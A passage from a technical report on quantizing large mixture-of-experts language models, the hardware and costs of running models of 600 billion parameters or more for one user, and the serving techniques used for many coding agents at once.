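| 2.5 | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Seven multiple-choice tests | 64.2 | 59.8 |
| 2 | Mixtral 8x7B | Eight multiple-choice tests | 72.7 | 58.7 |
| 2 | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Seven multiple-choice tests | 64.2 | 50.1 |
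| 2 | Qwen3-30B | Five multiple-choice tests | 75.9 | 72.2 |
| 2 | Qwen3-30B | Six tests with written answers | 80.9 | 68.6 |

The Mixtral figures come from *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026), where going from 16 bits to 3 reduced the model from 97 GB to 19 GB and lowered its score by about two points. Going from 3 bits to 2 saved another 6 GB and lowered the score by twelve more points. *GEMQ* (2026), the source of the DeepSeek-V2-Lite figures, found that the model scored 27% on MMLU at 2 bits, about what guessing would give. *MC#* (2025) found average losses of 1.3–3.3% at 3 bits and close to 30% at 2, with smaller losses in larger models.

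The last two rows of the table show the same model at the same precision, but it loses 4 points on one set of tests and 12 on the other. The multiple-choice tests only check which of the given answers the model rates most likely. When the model has to write out an answer, it builds on its own earlier tokens, so a small error can grow.

### What fails first

The table also shows which abilities get worse when Chen and colleagues store Qwen3-30B's experts at an average of 2 bits per weight. GPTQ gives every expert 2 bits. MxMoE, an earlier method, gives some experts more bits than others. ProQuant, their own method, gives experts 3, 2 or 0 bits, where 0 means deleting the expert.

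| Test | 16 bits | GPTQ | MxMoE | ProQuant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 96.4 | 91.3 | 81.4 | 94.5 |
| Competition maths (MATH-500) | 95.4 | 76.0 | 15.6 | 90.2 |
| Graduate science (GPQA-Diamond) | 55.1 | 36.4 | 21.7 | 46.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 87.7 | 81.2 | 75.8 | 84.5 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | 88.2 | 81.8 | 74.7 | 79.8 |
| Tool calling (BFCL-v3) | 63.0 | 45.3 | 30.1 | 52.1 |

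GPTQ and MxMoE lower scores on hard maths, hard science and tool calling much more than on school maths or general knowledge. MxMoE loses only 3 points on the multiple-choice tests but 80 on competition maths.

Deleting an expert does less harm than might be expected because the router sends its tokens to the next-best expert, which is stored in more bits. When the researchers replaced the 0-bit option (deletion) with a 1-bit option, the average score fell from 74.5 to 68.5. They argue that a badly damaged expert does more harm than a missing one. In a separate test, later layers could not repair the errors from 1-bit experts in the first layer.

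Deleting experts seems to reduce a model's knowledge, though. ProQuant scores below plain GPTQ on general knowledge, and when the researchers raised the limit on deletions from 10% to 30% of experts, the knowledge score fell steadily from 82.6 to 79.0. None of these tests covers obscure facts, which may well be the first facts lost. The researchers tested no model above 35 billion parameters, so the pattern may be milder in the largest models.

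Unsloth reports similar failures in its smallest files for Qwen3.8-27B. They loop, sometimes return nothing and fail at calling tools, although they still answer short factual questions. In Unsloth's tests, the smallest files choose the same next token as the 16-bit model about 77% of the time, but match it for 32 tokens in a row only about 8% of the time. The larger Q2_K file matches it for 32 tokens in a row about 25% of the time. Unsloth advises against using 1-bit files for agents.

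Yet Unsloth also advertises a 1-bit file of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash that scores 65.8% on DeepSWE, the public coding test, close to the 67.5% that Moonshot AI reports for the full Kimi K3. The two test set-ups may differ, and Unsloth has an interest in the result. The most likely explanation is that very large models lose less performance when their weights are stored in fewer bits, as the results in *MC#* also suggest. The files are also larger than their names imply. Unsloth's "1-bit" file of DeepSeek-V3.1, a 671-billion-parameter model, is 192 GB, or about 2.3 bits per parameter.

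### Models that already come at 4 bits

Until 2025, most developers released weights at 16 bits, or at 8 in DeepSeek's case, and users shrank them. Several leading developers now shrink the weights themselves before release. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in MXFP4, a 4-bit format, in August 2025. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking* describes a model that uses quantization-aware training to produce 4-bit weights. The company says these weights doubled generation speed without loss of quality. DeepSeek-V4-Pro stores its experts in 4-bit numbers and most other weights in 8-bit ones. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 with MXFP4 weights from the first stage of post-training onward.

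Outsiders cannot easily check whether these models lost quality. hudabey, in another *Kimi K3 GGUF*, notes that K3 has no higher-precision version to compare the released weights with. Storing weights in fewer bits saves memory and reading time, but DeepSeek says that on existing chips, multiplying a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one is no faster than multiplying two 8-bit numbers.

The 1.4 TB given above for Kimi K3 assumes exactly four bits per parameter, but the release takes about 1.56 TB. GrEarl counts 2.78 trillion parameters, of which 2.72 trillion are in the experts. At 4.25 bits each, including the scales, the experts take 1.445 TB. The remaining 0.06 trillion parameters are stored at 16 bits and take 0.12 TB. The total of 1.565 TB needs twenty H100s, two more than the 1.4 TB figure implies. By a similar count, 6block's direct conversion of V4-Pro takes 873 GB instead of 800 GB.

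### Shrinking a 4-bit release further

A 16-bit model can be shrunk almost fourfold with very little loss of quality. The developers of K3 and V4-Pro have already made that reduction. Converting these models to a higher precision is pointless because it cannot restore the information lost in rounding. 6block calculated that an ordinary 8-bit file of V4-Pro would be nearly twice the size of the original with no gain in quality, and that even a common 4-bit format would be 12% larger.

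Making a smaller file means rounding weights that DeepSeek has already rounded once. 6block made several such files and calculated their perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text.

| Format | Size | Bits per parameter | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3_K_M | 764 GB | 3.88 | 1.62 |
| IQ3_XXS | 620 GB | 3.15 | 1.67 |
| Q2_K | 587 GB | 2.99 | 1.76 |
| IQ1_M | 372 GB | 1.89 | 3.70 |
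| IQ1_S | 337 GB | 1.72 | 4.11 |

The first three files save between 13% and 33% of the memory, and their perplexity rises only a little. Below about 3 bits, perplexity more than doubles. 6block also built two files between Q2_K and IQ1_M in size but withdrew them because they did worse than the smallest file. 6block did not measure the original on the same short text, so the table cannot show how much the first step below 4 bits raises perplexity.

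Perplexity is also a weak guide to usefulness. In Chen and colleagues' 2-bit tests, the GEMQ method had better perplexity than plain GPTQ but averaged 50.4 on the tests with written answers, while GPTQ averaged 68.6. 6block ran no tests with written answers and warns that nobody has checked how well its smallest files follow instructions, handle long texts or do agent work.

GrEarl's Q2_K file of Kimi K3 takes 929 GB, 40% less than the release. Its weights differ from the released ones by 28%, by the measure that gave 10% in the eight-weight example. A 567 GB version differs by 46%. One user ran the 929 GB file on eight Nvidia B200 chips and reported coherent answers and well-formed tool calls, but GrEarl has no benchmark scores for it. Unsloth offers a 594 GB version that picks the same next token as the original about 79% of the time.

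A user short of memory could also choose a smaller model and run it without further compression. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and the same 4-bit experts as V4-Pro, should need about 155 GB, less than half the size of the smallest V4-Pro file. *MC#* found that heavily compressed large models beat small uncompressed ones, but it tested models that handle images as well as text and started from 16-bit weights.

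## The least hardware that runs a model of 600 billion parameters or more

At 4 bits per parameter, a model of 600 billion parameters takes at least 300 GB, about three times what the largest workstation graphics cards hold. Running one requires combining several chips or keeping some of the weights in slower storage. One person holding one conversation has four main options: a server with eight accelerators, a few linked desktop computers, a workstation that keeps most of the weights in ordinary memory, or a laptop that reads them from disk.

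A machine that can load the model may still be too slow to use. People read English at about five tokens per second, so a slower model keeps them waiting. Models that reason before they answer may generate 10,000 tokens first, which takes 8 minutes at 20 tokens per second and 28 hours at 0.1. Reading the prompt also takes time. A coding agent may start with 100,000 tokens of source code, which takes a bit over three minutes to read at 500 tokens per second and almost two hours at 15. The software can keep the KV cache between turns, so after the first read it only has to process new text.

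Older prices for these machines are out of date because memory chips have been scarce and expensive since late 2025. In 2025 a Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory cost about $9,500, and a newer model with 256 GB now costs the same. The prices below are for the second half of 2026 where available and are otherwise rough estimates.

### One server with eight accelerators

This is the only option that runs the largest models exactly as released and at full speed. vLLM's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, a guide to serving that model with the free program vLLM, puts the release at about 960 GB. That is more than 6block's 873 GB conversion, probably because the release includes an extra module that predicts tokens ahead. Eight Nvidia H200s, with 141 GB each, have 1,128 GB of memory in total. The model can handle a million tokens of text, but the guide sets a limit of 800,000 on this server because each chip keeps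 its own copy of the weights outside the experts, which leaves less room for the cache. Four of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, which fill one tray of a rack, have too little memory for the model, so the guide uses two trays.

Kimi K3 needs a larger server, because its release takes about 1.56 TB. Eight B200s nominally have 1,536 GB in total and less in practice, so the model narrowly fails to fit. Eight B300s or eight AMD MI355Xs have 288 GB each, for a total of 2,304 GB. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), the model "can barely fit" on a B300 server and needs at least sixteen of the older B200s. The remark about the B300s makes sense for a company with many customers, because each customer needs a separate cache, but the 740 GB left over is plenty for one user.

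Older chips also work if there are more of them. vLLM lists two servers of eight H200s as a verified setup for Moonshot AI's model, while Nvidia's deployment guide uses four such servers for one copy of Moonshot AI's K3. Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more accelerators for serving many users.

vLLM measured K3 at 118 tokens per second for a single user on sixteen of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The speed rose to 370 when a small draft model proposed several tokens at a time for K3 to check. The gain depends on how predictable the text is. K3 accepted about 4.7 tokens per step on coding and 2.6 on creative writing.

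These speeds are far below what memory bandwidth allows. Sixteen GB300s can read about 128 TB per second, and K3 must read about 52 GB per token, so the limit is almost 2,500 tokens per second. Without the draft model, the chips reach 5% of that limit. When so many chips serve one conversation, they spend most of their time passing data to each other and starting each small piece of work, so adding chips would not speed up a single user's output much.

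Price is the main drawback. Users discussing hardware on the Hugging Face page for Moonshot AI's K3 put new H100s at $25,000 to $30,000 each, and one guesses that a cluster to run K3 well would cost $1 million to $1.5 million. Another thinks used GPUs would cost at least $350,000. These figures are rough, as other users corrected several errors in the discussion. Eight new H100s at the quoted price would cost $200,000 to $240,000. H200s cost more, and the other server parts add to the total, so $300,000 is a reasonable guess for the V4-Pro machine. The machine also draws around 10 kilowatts, which is too much for an ordinary room.

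Renting avoids most of this. The cloud company Hyperstack ran K3 across several machines for $64 an hour at its spot rate, a discounted price for machines it can take back at short notice. Eight hours would cost about $500.

### Linked Macs

Owners can pool the unified memory of several Mac Studios, Apple's larger desktops, by connecting them with Thunderbolt 5 cables. The link supports remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine read another's memory without going through the usual network software.

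Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026 and designed it for this set-up. The model has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active, according to Digital Trends. It needs about 1 TB of memory, according to Engadget's *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs* (2026), so it takes two M5 Ultra machines with 512 GB each or four with 256 GB. Apple had not announced the price of the 512 GB machine when the model came out. Four 256 GB machines cost roughly $38,000 in total.

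The 1 TB suggests weights of about 8 bits, because 816 billion parameters take 816 GB at one byte each. At 4 bits plus scaling factors, they would take around 430 GB and fit on a single 512 GB Mac, with some loss of quality. That Mac would be the simplest computer that runs a model of this size from fast memory.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the model "runs great" on the new Macs, but Meta and Apple have an interest in that claim, and the better evidence is from older machines. Kimi K2 Thinking has a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. AppleInsider reports that it generated 21.6 tokens per second on two linked M3 Ultra Mac Studios and 28.3 on four, so doubling the hardware raised the speed by less than a third.

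K2 Thinking at 4 bits needs to read about 16 GB from memory per token, and one M3 Ultra reads about 800 GB per second, so its limit is about 50 tokens per second. Two machines reached 43% of that limit, and four reached 57%. Muse Spark Open needs to read 42 GB per token, which limits one M5 Ultra to about 29 tokens per second. If the same percentages hold, two M5 Ultras would generate about 12 tokens per second and four would generate about 16. A 4-bit version could roughly double these speeds. The estimate is crude, and actual speeds could be higher with the M5 Ultra's faster arithmetic or a draft model.

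Macs have long been slower at reading prompts than at writing. Willison, in *NVIDIA DGX Spark + Apple Mac Studio = 4x Faster LLM Inference*, describes how EXO Labs linked an M3 Ultra Mac to a DGX Spark, a small Nvidia desktop that computes faster but reads its memory more slowly. The pair ran a small model 2.8 times as fast because the Spark read the prompt and the Mac wrote the response.

The M5 generation reads prompts much faster than earlier Macs, but much more slowly than a graphics card. Hardware Corner's *Apple M5 Max for Local LLMs* (2026) tested a laptop with an M5 Max, a smaller chip than the M5 Ultra, on a model from Alibaba with 122 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active. With a prompt of 32,000 tokens, the laptop read 1,068 tokens per second and wrote 55. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation graphics card, read 2,582 and wrote 91.

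Muse Spark Open needs about four times as much arithmetic per token as that model. If an M5 Ultra computes about twice as fast as an M5 Max, it would process around 500 prompt tokens per second, so a 100,000-token prompt would take more than three minutes.

Linking Macs also takes patience. Geerling reports in *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio* that he could not upgrade the operating system over SSH, a text-only remote connection, so he used screen sharing to click through the menus on each Mac. When he linked two Macs over Thunderbolt without RDMA, both crashed within minutes of starting a standard arithmetic test.

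### Linked DGX Sparks

The DGX Spark has 128 GB of unified memory and a fast network port, which makes it easy to connect several together. Its memory bandwidth is only 273 GB per second, less than a quarter of the M5 Ultra's. It went on sale in October 2025 at $3,999. In the K3 discussion, a user estimated that sixteen Sparks with networking cost about $100,000, or $6,250 each. At that rate, four would cost about $25,000, compared with $16,000 at the launch price. Some of the difference is networking equipment, but most of it is probably the rise in memory prices.

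Owners have mostly used these clusters for GLM-5.2, a Z.ai model with about 750 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active. *Fitting a high-quality REAP-less GLM-5.2 onto 4x DGX Spark*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, describes how one owner fit a 410 GB version onto four machines while avoiding REAP, a method of deleting experts. The weights take about 103 GB of each machine's 128 GB, and the rest has to hold the operating system, the software, the cache and working space. Whether the model ran at all depended on a few gigabytes, so the owner shut down the graphical desktop, printing, Bluetooth and other services, and stored the cache in 8 bits because a 16-bit cache did not fit.

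The machine handles one request at a time, with up to 131,072 tokens of text. It reads long prompts at 450 to 500 tokens per second and writes about 15 tokens per second after short prompts and 13 after long ones. Reading a prompt of 112,000 tokens takes almost four minutes. The owner sent the same prompt to a machine with eight RTX PRO 6000s, which read it in 40 seconds, at about 2,800 tokens per second. The eight cards wrote 106 tokens per second after a short coding prompt but only 13 after this long one, so they lost almost all of their advantage in writing speed.

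Other owners did better on four Sparks. In *GLM 5.2 on 4x GB10s* (GB10 is the chip in the Spark), an owner connected the machines in a ring without a switch and measured 796 to 876 tokens per second for reading and about 20 for writing. The speeds barely changed as the context grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. *GLM-5.2 (unpruned) @ 200K context on 4× DGX Spark* reports 27 tokens per second for one user.

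By contrast, *GLM-5.2 IQ4_XS on 4× GB10* reports only 6.3 tokens per second from four machines with the same chip and a smaller file of 365 GB, largely because of the software. That owner used llama.cpp, which normally gives each machine some of the layers, so only one machine reads weights at a time. At about 19 GB per token, this limits the speed to 14 tokens per second. The faster set-ups used vLLM to split every layer across all four machines, which read at the same time and raise the limit to around 50 tokens per second. They also have the model predict tokens ahead. In both cases the measured speed is about half of the limit or less.

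Some owners also change the model to save memory. In *GLM-5.2 on a 4× GB10 cluster*, an owner deleted 15% of the experts, which freed about 12 GB per machine and made room for 256,000 tokens of text. The cluster generated 20 to 22 tokens per second, but the post does not show how the deletion affected the answers.

*GLM-5.2 Hybrid v3*, a 410 GB version on Hugging Face, shows a less obvious loss. It reports that its weights choose the same next token as the 16-bit model 93.9% of the time, far more often than the smallest files in Unsloth's tests. But the model uses 56% more reasoning tokens before it answers. It writes about 24 tokens per second on four Sparks, so it finishes reasoning only as fast as the 16-bit model would at 15 tokens per second.

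Sixteen Sparks would have 2,048 GB of memory, enough for the full Kimi K3. The user who estimated the cost of such a cluster said that owners had linked sixteen machines but had not yet run K3 on them. The cluster could read 4.4 TB per second from memory, which limits K3 to about 84 tokens per second. Judging by GLM-5.2, the real speed would be well under half of that.

### What fits in 384 GB

Three Sparks have 384 GB, which is about the least fast memory that holds GLM-5.2 without heavy compression. The most bits each parameter can have is:

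384 billion bytes × 8 ÷ 753 billion parameters = 4.08 bits

Some sources give 744 billion parameters, apparently because they leave out the extra layer that predicts tokens ahead. That count would allow 4.13 bits per parameter. With either count, the limit is about 4.1 bits if the memory holds nothing else. Most 4-bit formats use more than that once they include scales, and the 410 GB file uses 4.4. Keeping 10 GB free on each machine for everything else lowers the limit to about 3.8 bits. Owners have nevertheless run GLM-5.2 on three Sparks and report about 16 tokens per second. At $6,250 each, the three would cost about $19,000.

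Four RTX PRO 6000 cards, with 96 GB each, also have 384 GB in total. The Hugging Face page *GLM 5.2 EXL3 FQ segments* lists a version with a nominal 3 bits per weight that takes up 316.4 GB, or 3.4 bits per parameter on average. That leaves 68 GB for the cache and working space. A project listing on GitHub shows this version running on the four cards.

The cards are much faster than the Sparks. *GLM 5.2 TR3 Vision* reports that this version writes about 71 tokens per second after a short prompt. It reads 1,804 tokens per second with a prompt of 8,000 tokens, 926 with 131,000 and 853 with 400,000, so the longest prompt takes almost eight minutes to read. These tests include an add-on that lets the model accept images and slows its reading of long texts. Each card can read its memory at about 1.8 TB per second, almost seven times as fast as a Spark.

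The cards sold for around $8,500 each in 2025. Four of them plus a computer to hold them probably cost $40,000 or more now. That is roughly double the price of three Sparks, and the model generates text more than four times as fast, at somewhat lower precision.

### Ordinary memory with one graphics card

Ordinary computer memory costs much less per gigabyte than an accelerator's memory but is slower, so speed depends on which weights go where. llama.cpp can place each group of weights separately. KTransformers, which Tsinghua University researchers helped develop, does the same and focuses on mixture-of-experts models. Both programs usually keep the attention layers, the shared experts, the router and the KV cache on the graphics card and put the other experts in ordinary memory.

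*Running a 744B Model on Strix Halo with Colibri*, a post on the blog Sleeping Robots, reports that GLM-5.2 at 4 bits has 9.9 GB of weights that every token uses and about 370 GB of experts, of which one token needs about 11 GB, or 3%. One gigabyte of card memory therefore saves a full gigabyte of slow reading per token when it holds weights that every token uses, such as attention weights, but only about 0.03 GB on average when it holds experts.

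The cache also belongs on the card, because attention uses it for every token. The Spark owner who fitted 132,096 tokens needed about 7 GB for the cache across four machines. Adding the 9.9 GB of weights makes about 17 GB, so a card with 24 GB is enough for a long conversation. The other 370 GB of weights can sit in a server's memory.

The main processor then does the arithmetic for the experts, which is usually the bottleneck. In *Performance report UD-Q3_K_XL on RTX 5090 + 384GB DDR5*, SlavikF ran a 3-bit version of GLM-5.2 with llama.cpp on a 12-core Intel Xeon workstation with 384 GB of memory and an Nvidia RTX 5090. The machine processed the prompt at 15.3 tokens per second and generated the answer at 4.2. A prompt of 1,312 tokens took 85 seconds, and an answer of 3,225 tokens took almost 13 minutes.

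Arithmetic explains these speeds better than memory bandwidth does. With all eight of its memory channels in use, the Xeon can read about 300 GB per second, enough for roughly 30 tokens per second at 3 bits. But GLM-5.2 needs about 80 billion FLOP per token, more than half of it in the experts, so reading 15 tokens per second takes about 1.2 trillion FLOP per second, which is about what a dozen processor cores can do. The RTX 5090 can do around 100 trillion, but it has to wait for the processor.

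KTransformers reduces this problem by using matrix instructions built into recent Xeon processors, and more cores also help. But at the speed SlavikF measured, a prompt of 100,000 tokens would take 1.8 hours to process. Such a machine could answer a short question at close to reading speed, but it would be almost useless for running a coding agent.

The price is harder to estimate because the main part of it is server memory, which has become much more expensive. A machine like SlavikF's might cost $10,000 to $15,000 to build at late-2026 prices. That is more than half the price of three Sparks, which generate text almost four times as fast. The saving over three Sparks was larger before the memory shortage, and someone who already owns a server with enough memory only has to buy the graphics card.

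Several old graphics cards can hold a larger share of the weights. AI-Radar's *The community call and the first benchmark* relays a Reddit user's report of running a 2-bit version of GLM-5.2 at 7.8 tokens per second on six RTX 3090s, a card from 2020, with 128 GB of ordinary memory. The cards and ordinary memory totalled 272 GB, so the user had to use 2 bits, which hurts written answers, hard maths and tool calling most.

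### Weights on disk

The cheapest way to run such a model is to leave the experts on an ordinary solid-state disk. Colibri, a free program, runs GLM-5.2 this way on a laptop with 25 GB of memory and no graphics card. *Show HN* describes it as a one-person project of about 1,300 lines of code, written and tested on a 12-core laptop because no better hardware was available.

Colibri keeps in memory the 9.9 GB of weights that every token uses and stores the 19,456 experts on disk. For each token, the router picks 8 of the 256 experts in each of 75 layers, and the program reads those 600 experts from disk, about 11 GB at about 19 MB each. Recently used experts stay in memory while there is room, in case the next token needs them. codeKK's *colibri*, a copy of the project's introduction, explains that the method relies on the mixture-of-experts design.

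According to *GLM-5.2 — colibrì int4 container*, Colibri runs GLM-5.2 from a 4-bit file of about 370 GB, which its maker converted from a 756 GB version at 8 bits. Ferreira (2026), in *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model*, reported a 1.5 TB model running on 25 GB of memory, but 1.5 TB is the model's size at 16 bits. A Colibri user therefore gives up as much precision as the Spark owners do, and needs about 370 GB of disk space instead of 1.5 TB.

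KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, reports that the author measured 0.05 to 0.1 tokens per second from a cold start, on a disk that read about 1 GB per second. At that rate, reading the 11 GB needed for each token takes 11 seconds, or 0.09 tokens per second, so the disk accounts for almost all of the time. A 500-token answer takes about one and a half to three hours.

A faster disk, more memory for recently used experts, and predicting tokens ahead all increase speed. The Italian firm noze cites users who measured 0.3 to 1.2 tokens per second. Borio (2026), in *I tried to run GLM-5.2 on a 64GB Mac*, got around 2 tokens per second with a different program and a 244 GB file, once the memory had filled with useful experts. That file has about 2.6 bits per parameter, so its answers are probably noticeably worse than Colibri's.

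In prefill, one reading of an expert serves many tokens, so the disk slows long prompts less than one might expect. The processor must still do the arithmetic for every token. A 12-core laptop would hardly beat the 15 tokens per second of SlavikF's workstation, so a prompt of 100,000 tokens would take about two hours or more even if disk reads took no time.

Colibri therefore runs the model too slowly for conversation, but it could still do work that nobody is waiting for. At one token per second, a laptop generates 86,000 tokens a day, about the length of a short novel. At 0.1 tokens per second, it generates fewer than 9,000.

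### Price per token per second

The table combines the prices and speeds for one user. Writing speeds include predicting tokens ahead where the measured set-up used it. The V4-Pro speed is a guess based on K3's 118 tokens per second without a draft model, since V4-Pro reads about half as much per token but runs on slower chips. The Mac speeds and the prices marked "est." are also estimates.

| Machine | Model | Price | Time to read 100,000 tokens | Writing speed (tokens/s) | Price per token/s |
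|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 GB300s | Kimi K3, as released | $1–1.5 million (est.) | Seconds (est.) | 370 | $2,700–4,100 |
| 8 H200s | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, as released | $300,000 (est.) | Seconds (est.) | 100 (est.) | $3,000 |
| 4 RTX PRO 6000s | GLM-5.2, 3 bits | $40,000 (est.) | 2 minutes | 71 | $560 |
| 4 Mac Studios, 256 GB each | Muse Spark Open, about 8 bits | $38,000 | 3 minutes (est.) | 16 (est.) | $2,400 |
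| 4 DGX Sparks | GLM-5.2, 4 bits | $25,000 | 2–4 minutes | 13–27 | $900–1,900 |
| 12-core Xeon, 384 GB, RTX 5090 | GLM-5.2, 3 bits | $10,000–15,000 (est.) | 1.8 hours | 4.2 | $2,400–3,600 |
| Laptop, 25 GB, weights on disk | GLM-5.2, 4 bits | $1,000 (est.) | 2 hours or more (est.) | 0.05–0.1 | $10,000–20,000 |

The laptop has the lowest purchase price but the highest price per token per second. If it reached the 1.2 tokens per second that some users report, that figure would fall to about $800, close to the best Spark result, but it would still take hours to process a long prompt. At the estimated price, the four workstation cards are clearly the best value for one user. If they cost 50% more, they would be only slightly better value than the fastest Spark cluster. The servers look expensive here because a single conversation uses only a few percent of their memory bandwidth.

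## Serving many AI agents at once

A company that serves a model to the public can use the capacity one conversation leaves idle to handle other users' requests. More and more of those requests come from agents, which are models that work through a long task in many steps and run commands, read files or search the web between steps.

### How agents differ from chat

An agent sends its next request as soon as its last command finishes, while a person in a chat sends a short message, then reads the reply and thinks before sending another. Each agent request repeats the instructions, the tool descriptions and everything that has happened in the task so far.

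Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, recorded this traffic at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that studies AI chips. Staff used Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, through a program that logged their requests. It logged 3.4 million requests totaling 610 billion tokens. In the 393 sessions that the firm released, the median request had 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens, and the median gap before the next request was 3.84 seconds. About 44% of the sessions started subagents, which handle parts of the task in parallel and typically last two or three minutes.

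Older speed tests mostly used prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, but in a sample from one firm, agents read hundreds of tokens for each one they wrote. Agents elsewhere may read less, partly because Claude Code adds more instructions to each request than some other agent software.

### Batching

Batching is the main reason a busy server is cheap. During decode, a chip takes the same time to read the weights whether it serves one user or a hundred. The server therefore takes the latest token from every running request, reads the weights once and computes the next token for all of them. When one request finishes, a waiting one takes its place at the next step, so the batch stays full.

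When the 7B model runs on an H100, reading the weights takes about 300 times as long as the arithmetic for one token, so the chip can do the arithmetic for about 300 users while it reads the weights once. Serving 300 users at once would raise total output from 240 tokens per second to about 70,000, with little change in each user's speed, but the actual gain is smaller because the chip must also read every user's KV cache. Beyond 300 users, the arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights, and each new user slows down the rest.

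### Spreading experts over many GPUs

Mixture-of-experts models need much larger batches. Kimi K3 sends each token through 16 of its 896 experts, so each expert processes one token in 56 on average. A batch of 300 tokens gives each expert only about five, so the chip reads that expert's weights to do very little work. Giving each expert an average of 300 tokens would take a batch of almost 17,000.

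Operators get closer to this by pooling the users of many GPUs and giving each GPU different experts. The GPU that holds a user's cache runs the attention step, and the router picks the experts. The GPU then sends the token's intermediate results to the GPUs that hold those experts. Those GPUs process tokens from all users together and send the results back. Pooling also saves memory. K3's experts take about 1.4 TB, so eight separate B300 servers would use 11.6 TB of their combined 18.4 TB to store eight copies. Sharing one copy frees about 10 TB for users' caches.

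This adds traffic between the GPUs in every layer. Yuan, Xi and Liu (2026), in *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control*, simulated 32 GPUs running four open models, including K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Communication that the chips could not overlap with computation took 90% to 96% of the time. Splitting each calculation across 16 GPUs and the experts across two groups took about four times as long as splitting each calculation across two GPUs and the experts across 16 groups. The simulation covered only prompts of 4,096 tokens and left out much of what a real service does, so it is better evidence for the ranking of layouts than for actual speeds.

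Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 accelerators for K3 for this reason. According to Hyperstack, the company advises that inference becomes more efficient when more chips share a high-bandwidth connection. Nvidia's racks of 72 GPUs have such a connection, while eight ordinary servers on a slower network have enough chips but lack the fast links. Northflank, a cloud company, notes that Moonshot AI has not published a minimum number of accelerators. The advice is for serving many users cheaply, and one user can run the model on eight B300s.

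### Reusing the cache between steps

Processing a 142,000-token prompt with DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes about 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP, or 14 seconds on an H100 at full speed. If an agent repeated this at every step, most of the server's computation would go to text the model had already processed. Prefix caching avoids this repetition.

The server divides each prompt into blocks and computes a short fingerprint of each block together with all the blocks before it. It loads the saved keys and values for the blocks whose fingerprints match those of an earlier prompt, and computes only the rest. The match has to start at the beginning of the prompt because a token's keys and values depend on everything before it. This works well for agents because each request usually repeats the previous one and adds a little at the end. With 95% of the prompt in the cache, the time to process it falls from 14 seconds to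 0.7.

The saved caches fill up GPU memory, so operators move some of them to the server's ordinary memory. Quilici and colleagues report that in one test, an AMD server reloaded the cache for 32,000 tokens in 0.32 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds to recompute it. Keeping caches in GPU memory is still much better. According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, a server of eight B300s running 384 agent sessions at once held about 43 million tokens of cache and had 91% of its prompt tokens cached in GPU memory. Eight B200s held 22 million tokens and, with 196 sessions, had only 73% cached in GPU memory and nearly 20% in ordinary memory. The B300 has only 50% more memory than the B200, but the weights take up the same space on both, so the room left for the cache more than doubles.

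Prefix caching is also easy to get wrong. If a session returns to a GPU that does not hold its cache, the server has to process the prompt from the beginning. This happened in a test of MiniMax M3, another open-weight model, where the server reused 29% of the prompt tokens when it could have reused 96%. An AMD program found the right caches but discarded most of them because a small piece was missing, and a fix raised its reuse from 5.6% to 96%. The worst failure was in SGLang, a widely used serving program, where a bug put transferred caches in the wrong positions. A speed test alone would have missed this error, but in a test with a shared prompt of 127,500 tokens, the model found a hidden fact in only 2 of 128 attempts before the fix and in all 128 after it.

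### Separate machines for prefill and decode

Prefill and decode strain different parts of a chip. *Kimi K3 from day zero*, by Umans AI, which hosts the model, argues that doing both on one machine makes each worse. A long prompt can occupy the chips for seconds while every other user waits for the next token.

In a split set-up, one group of GPUs processes the prompt and builds the cache, then sends the cache over a fast link to a second group, which generates the answer. The operator can size each group for its own work. The first group can also send the cache in pieces while it is still processing the prompt, so the second group starts sooner.

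Splitting prefill and decode across machines does not always help. On AMD's MI355X chips, Quilici and colleagues found that it gave slight gains at high load and worse results at low load. A simpler remedy is to make a shared machine alternate between the two. When SGLang's developers forced rounds of decode between prefills of V4-Pro, output rose by 141%, but the median wait for the first token grew from 36.5 to 59 seconds.

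### Drafting several tokens at a time

In speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts the next few tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass. The main model keeps the tokens before the first wrong one, which it replaces with its own prediction.

Speculative decoding works best when the server has spare computing capacity, as it does with a single user. On a busy server, each rejected guess uses capacity that another user needed. DeepSeek's draft module for V4.1-Flash therefore varies the number of guesses checked according to its confidence.

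Software can matter more than the chip. K3 does not fit in the memory of eight B200s, so operators split its layers across servers. Until recently, vLLM could not use drafting on a model split this way. For a while, this software limitation put the B200 far behind AMD's MI355X on K3.

### Speed per user against total output

An operator chooses how many users share a batch. A larger batch spreads the cost of each GPU-hour over more tokens, but every step takes longer, so each user gets a slower reply. InferenceX, a public benchmark from SemiAnalysis, measures this tradeoff by running the same workload with increasing numbers of simultaneous users.

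Faster replies can cost much more per token. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T* gives figures for Moonshot AI's earlier one-trillion-parameter model at 4 bits, with 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers. At 64 tokens per second per user, the GB200 rack handled about 1,200 requests at once for $0.058 per million tokens. At 141 tokens per second, 2.2 times as fast, it handled 27 requests at once for $0.705 per million tokens, about twelve times as much.

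The next table shows results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 4 bits on replayed agent sessions. The GB200 and GB300 are the 72-GPU rack versions of Nvidia's B200 and B300. The figures come from SemiAnalysis's published GB300 results and its pages on the GB200 and B200. The costs are for a large cloud company that owns the chips.

| Chip | Speed per user (tokens/s) | Total tokens/s per chip | Cost per million tokens |
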